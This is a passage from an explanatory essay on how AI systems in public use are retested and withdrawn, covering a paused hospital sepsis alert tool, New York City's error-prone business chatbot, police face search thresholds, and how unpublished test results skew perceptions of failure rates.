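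Some of those extra alerts may have been reasonable, because covid patients were very ill and hospitals had sent many healthier people home. The hospital paused the software without waiting to find out. Nurses could still look for sepsis as they had before the software existed, and the hospital could turn it back on later. The hospital acted on complaints and a count of alerts, however, so the case is little help in judging the value of scheduled tests.

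Outsiders sometimes do the testing. For *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), reporters at The Markup questioned a chatbot that New York City had launched to advise businesses. It wrongly told them that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips. The city strengthened the chatbot's warnings but kept it running. Almost two years later, in January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to end it while looking for budget savings. The test results were only part of the reason, since the faults had been public throughout and it took a change of leadership and a shortage of money to end the project.

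| System | Evidence | Response | Time from evidence to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| British police face search | Laboratory test of false matches by group | Threshold raised, then lowered again; replacement bought | At least 15 months until replacement |
| Michigan's sepsis alerts | Nurses' complaints about too many alerts | Alerts paused | Probably weeks |
| New York City's chatbot | Reporters' test questions | Warnings, then a decision to close it | About 22 months until the decision to close |

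### Results that nobody publishes

Three cases can't show how often testing leads to a withdrawal, because organisations publish so few of their results. If the benefits office retests its AI, finds an error rate of 5.2% and keeps using it, the result isn't newsworthy. If it finds 12% and goes back to sorting by hand, the director has little to gain from telling anyone, and the supplier may prefer that nobody knows.

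Published cases could make failures look more or less common than they are. Suppose 1,000 organisations retest an AI system and 100 find a serious decline. Ten of those failures become public, mostly through journalists or lawsuits, and five of the other 900 organisations publish their good results. Readers would see ten failures in 15 cases, or 67%, when the true rate was 10%. If suppliers instead persuaded 50 satisfied customers to publish case studies and only one failure became public, readers would see a failure rate of 2%.

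This kind of selection probably explains why some medical failures became well known. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses four of them, including Epic's sepsis model, IBM's Watson for Oncology and an algorithm that disadvantaged black patients because it used the cost of care to estimate need. Such cases are good evidence of how AI can fail in a hospital and who failed to notice, but they can't show whether a typical hospital tool fails.

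Even formal trials often have no public results. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only 12 of those had posted results. Some of the other trials may still have been running. Hospitals usually have no register for local retests, so nobody can count how many go unreported.

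Federal inventories could fill part of this gap with little extra work. They already record that an agency has retired or reclassified a use. If they also gave the reason and the latest test result against the baseline, readers could see whether the change followed a failed test or unfinished paperwork. Agencies would have to keep the entry after retiring the tool, and some law enforcement results might have to stay confidential. But other employers would learn more from a sentence explaining why ICE's résumé screener lasted only six months, for example, than from its whole current entry.
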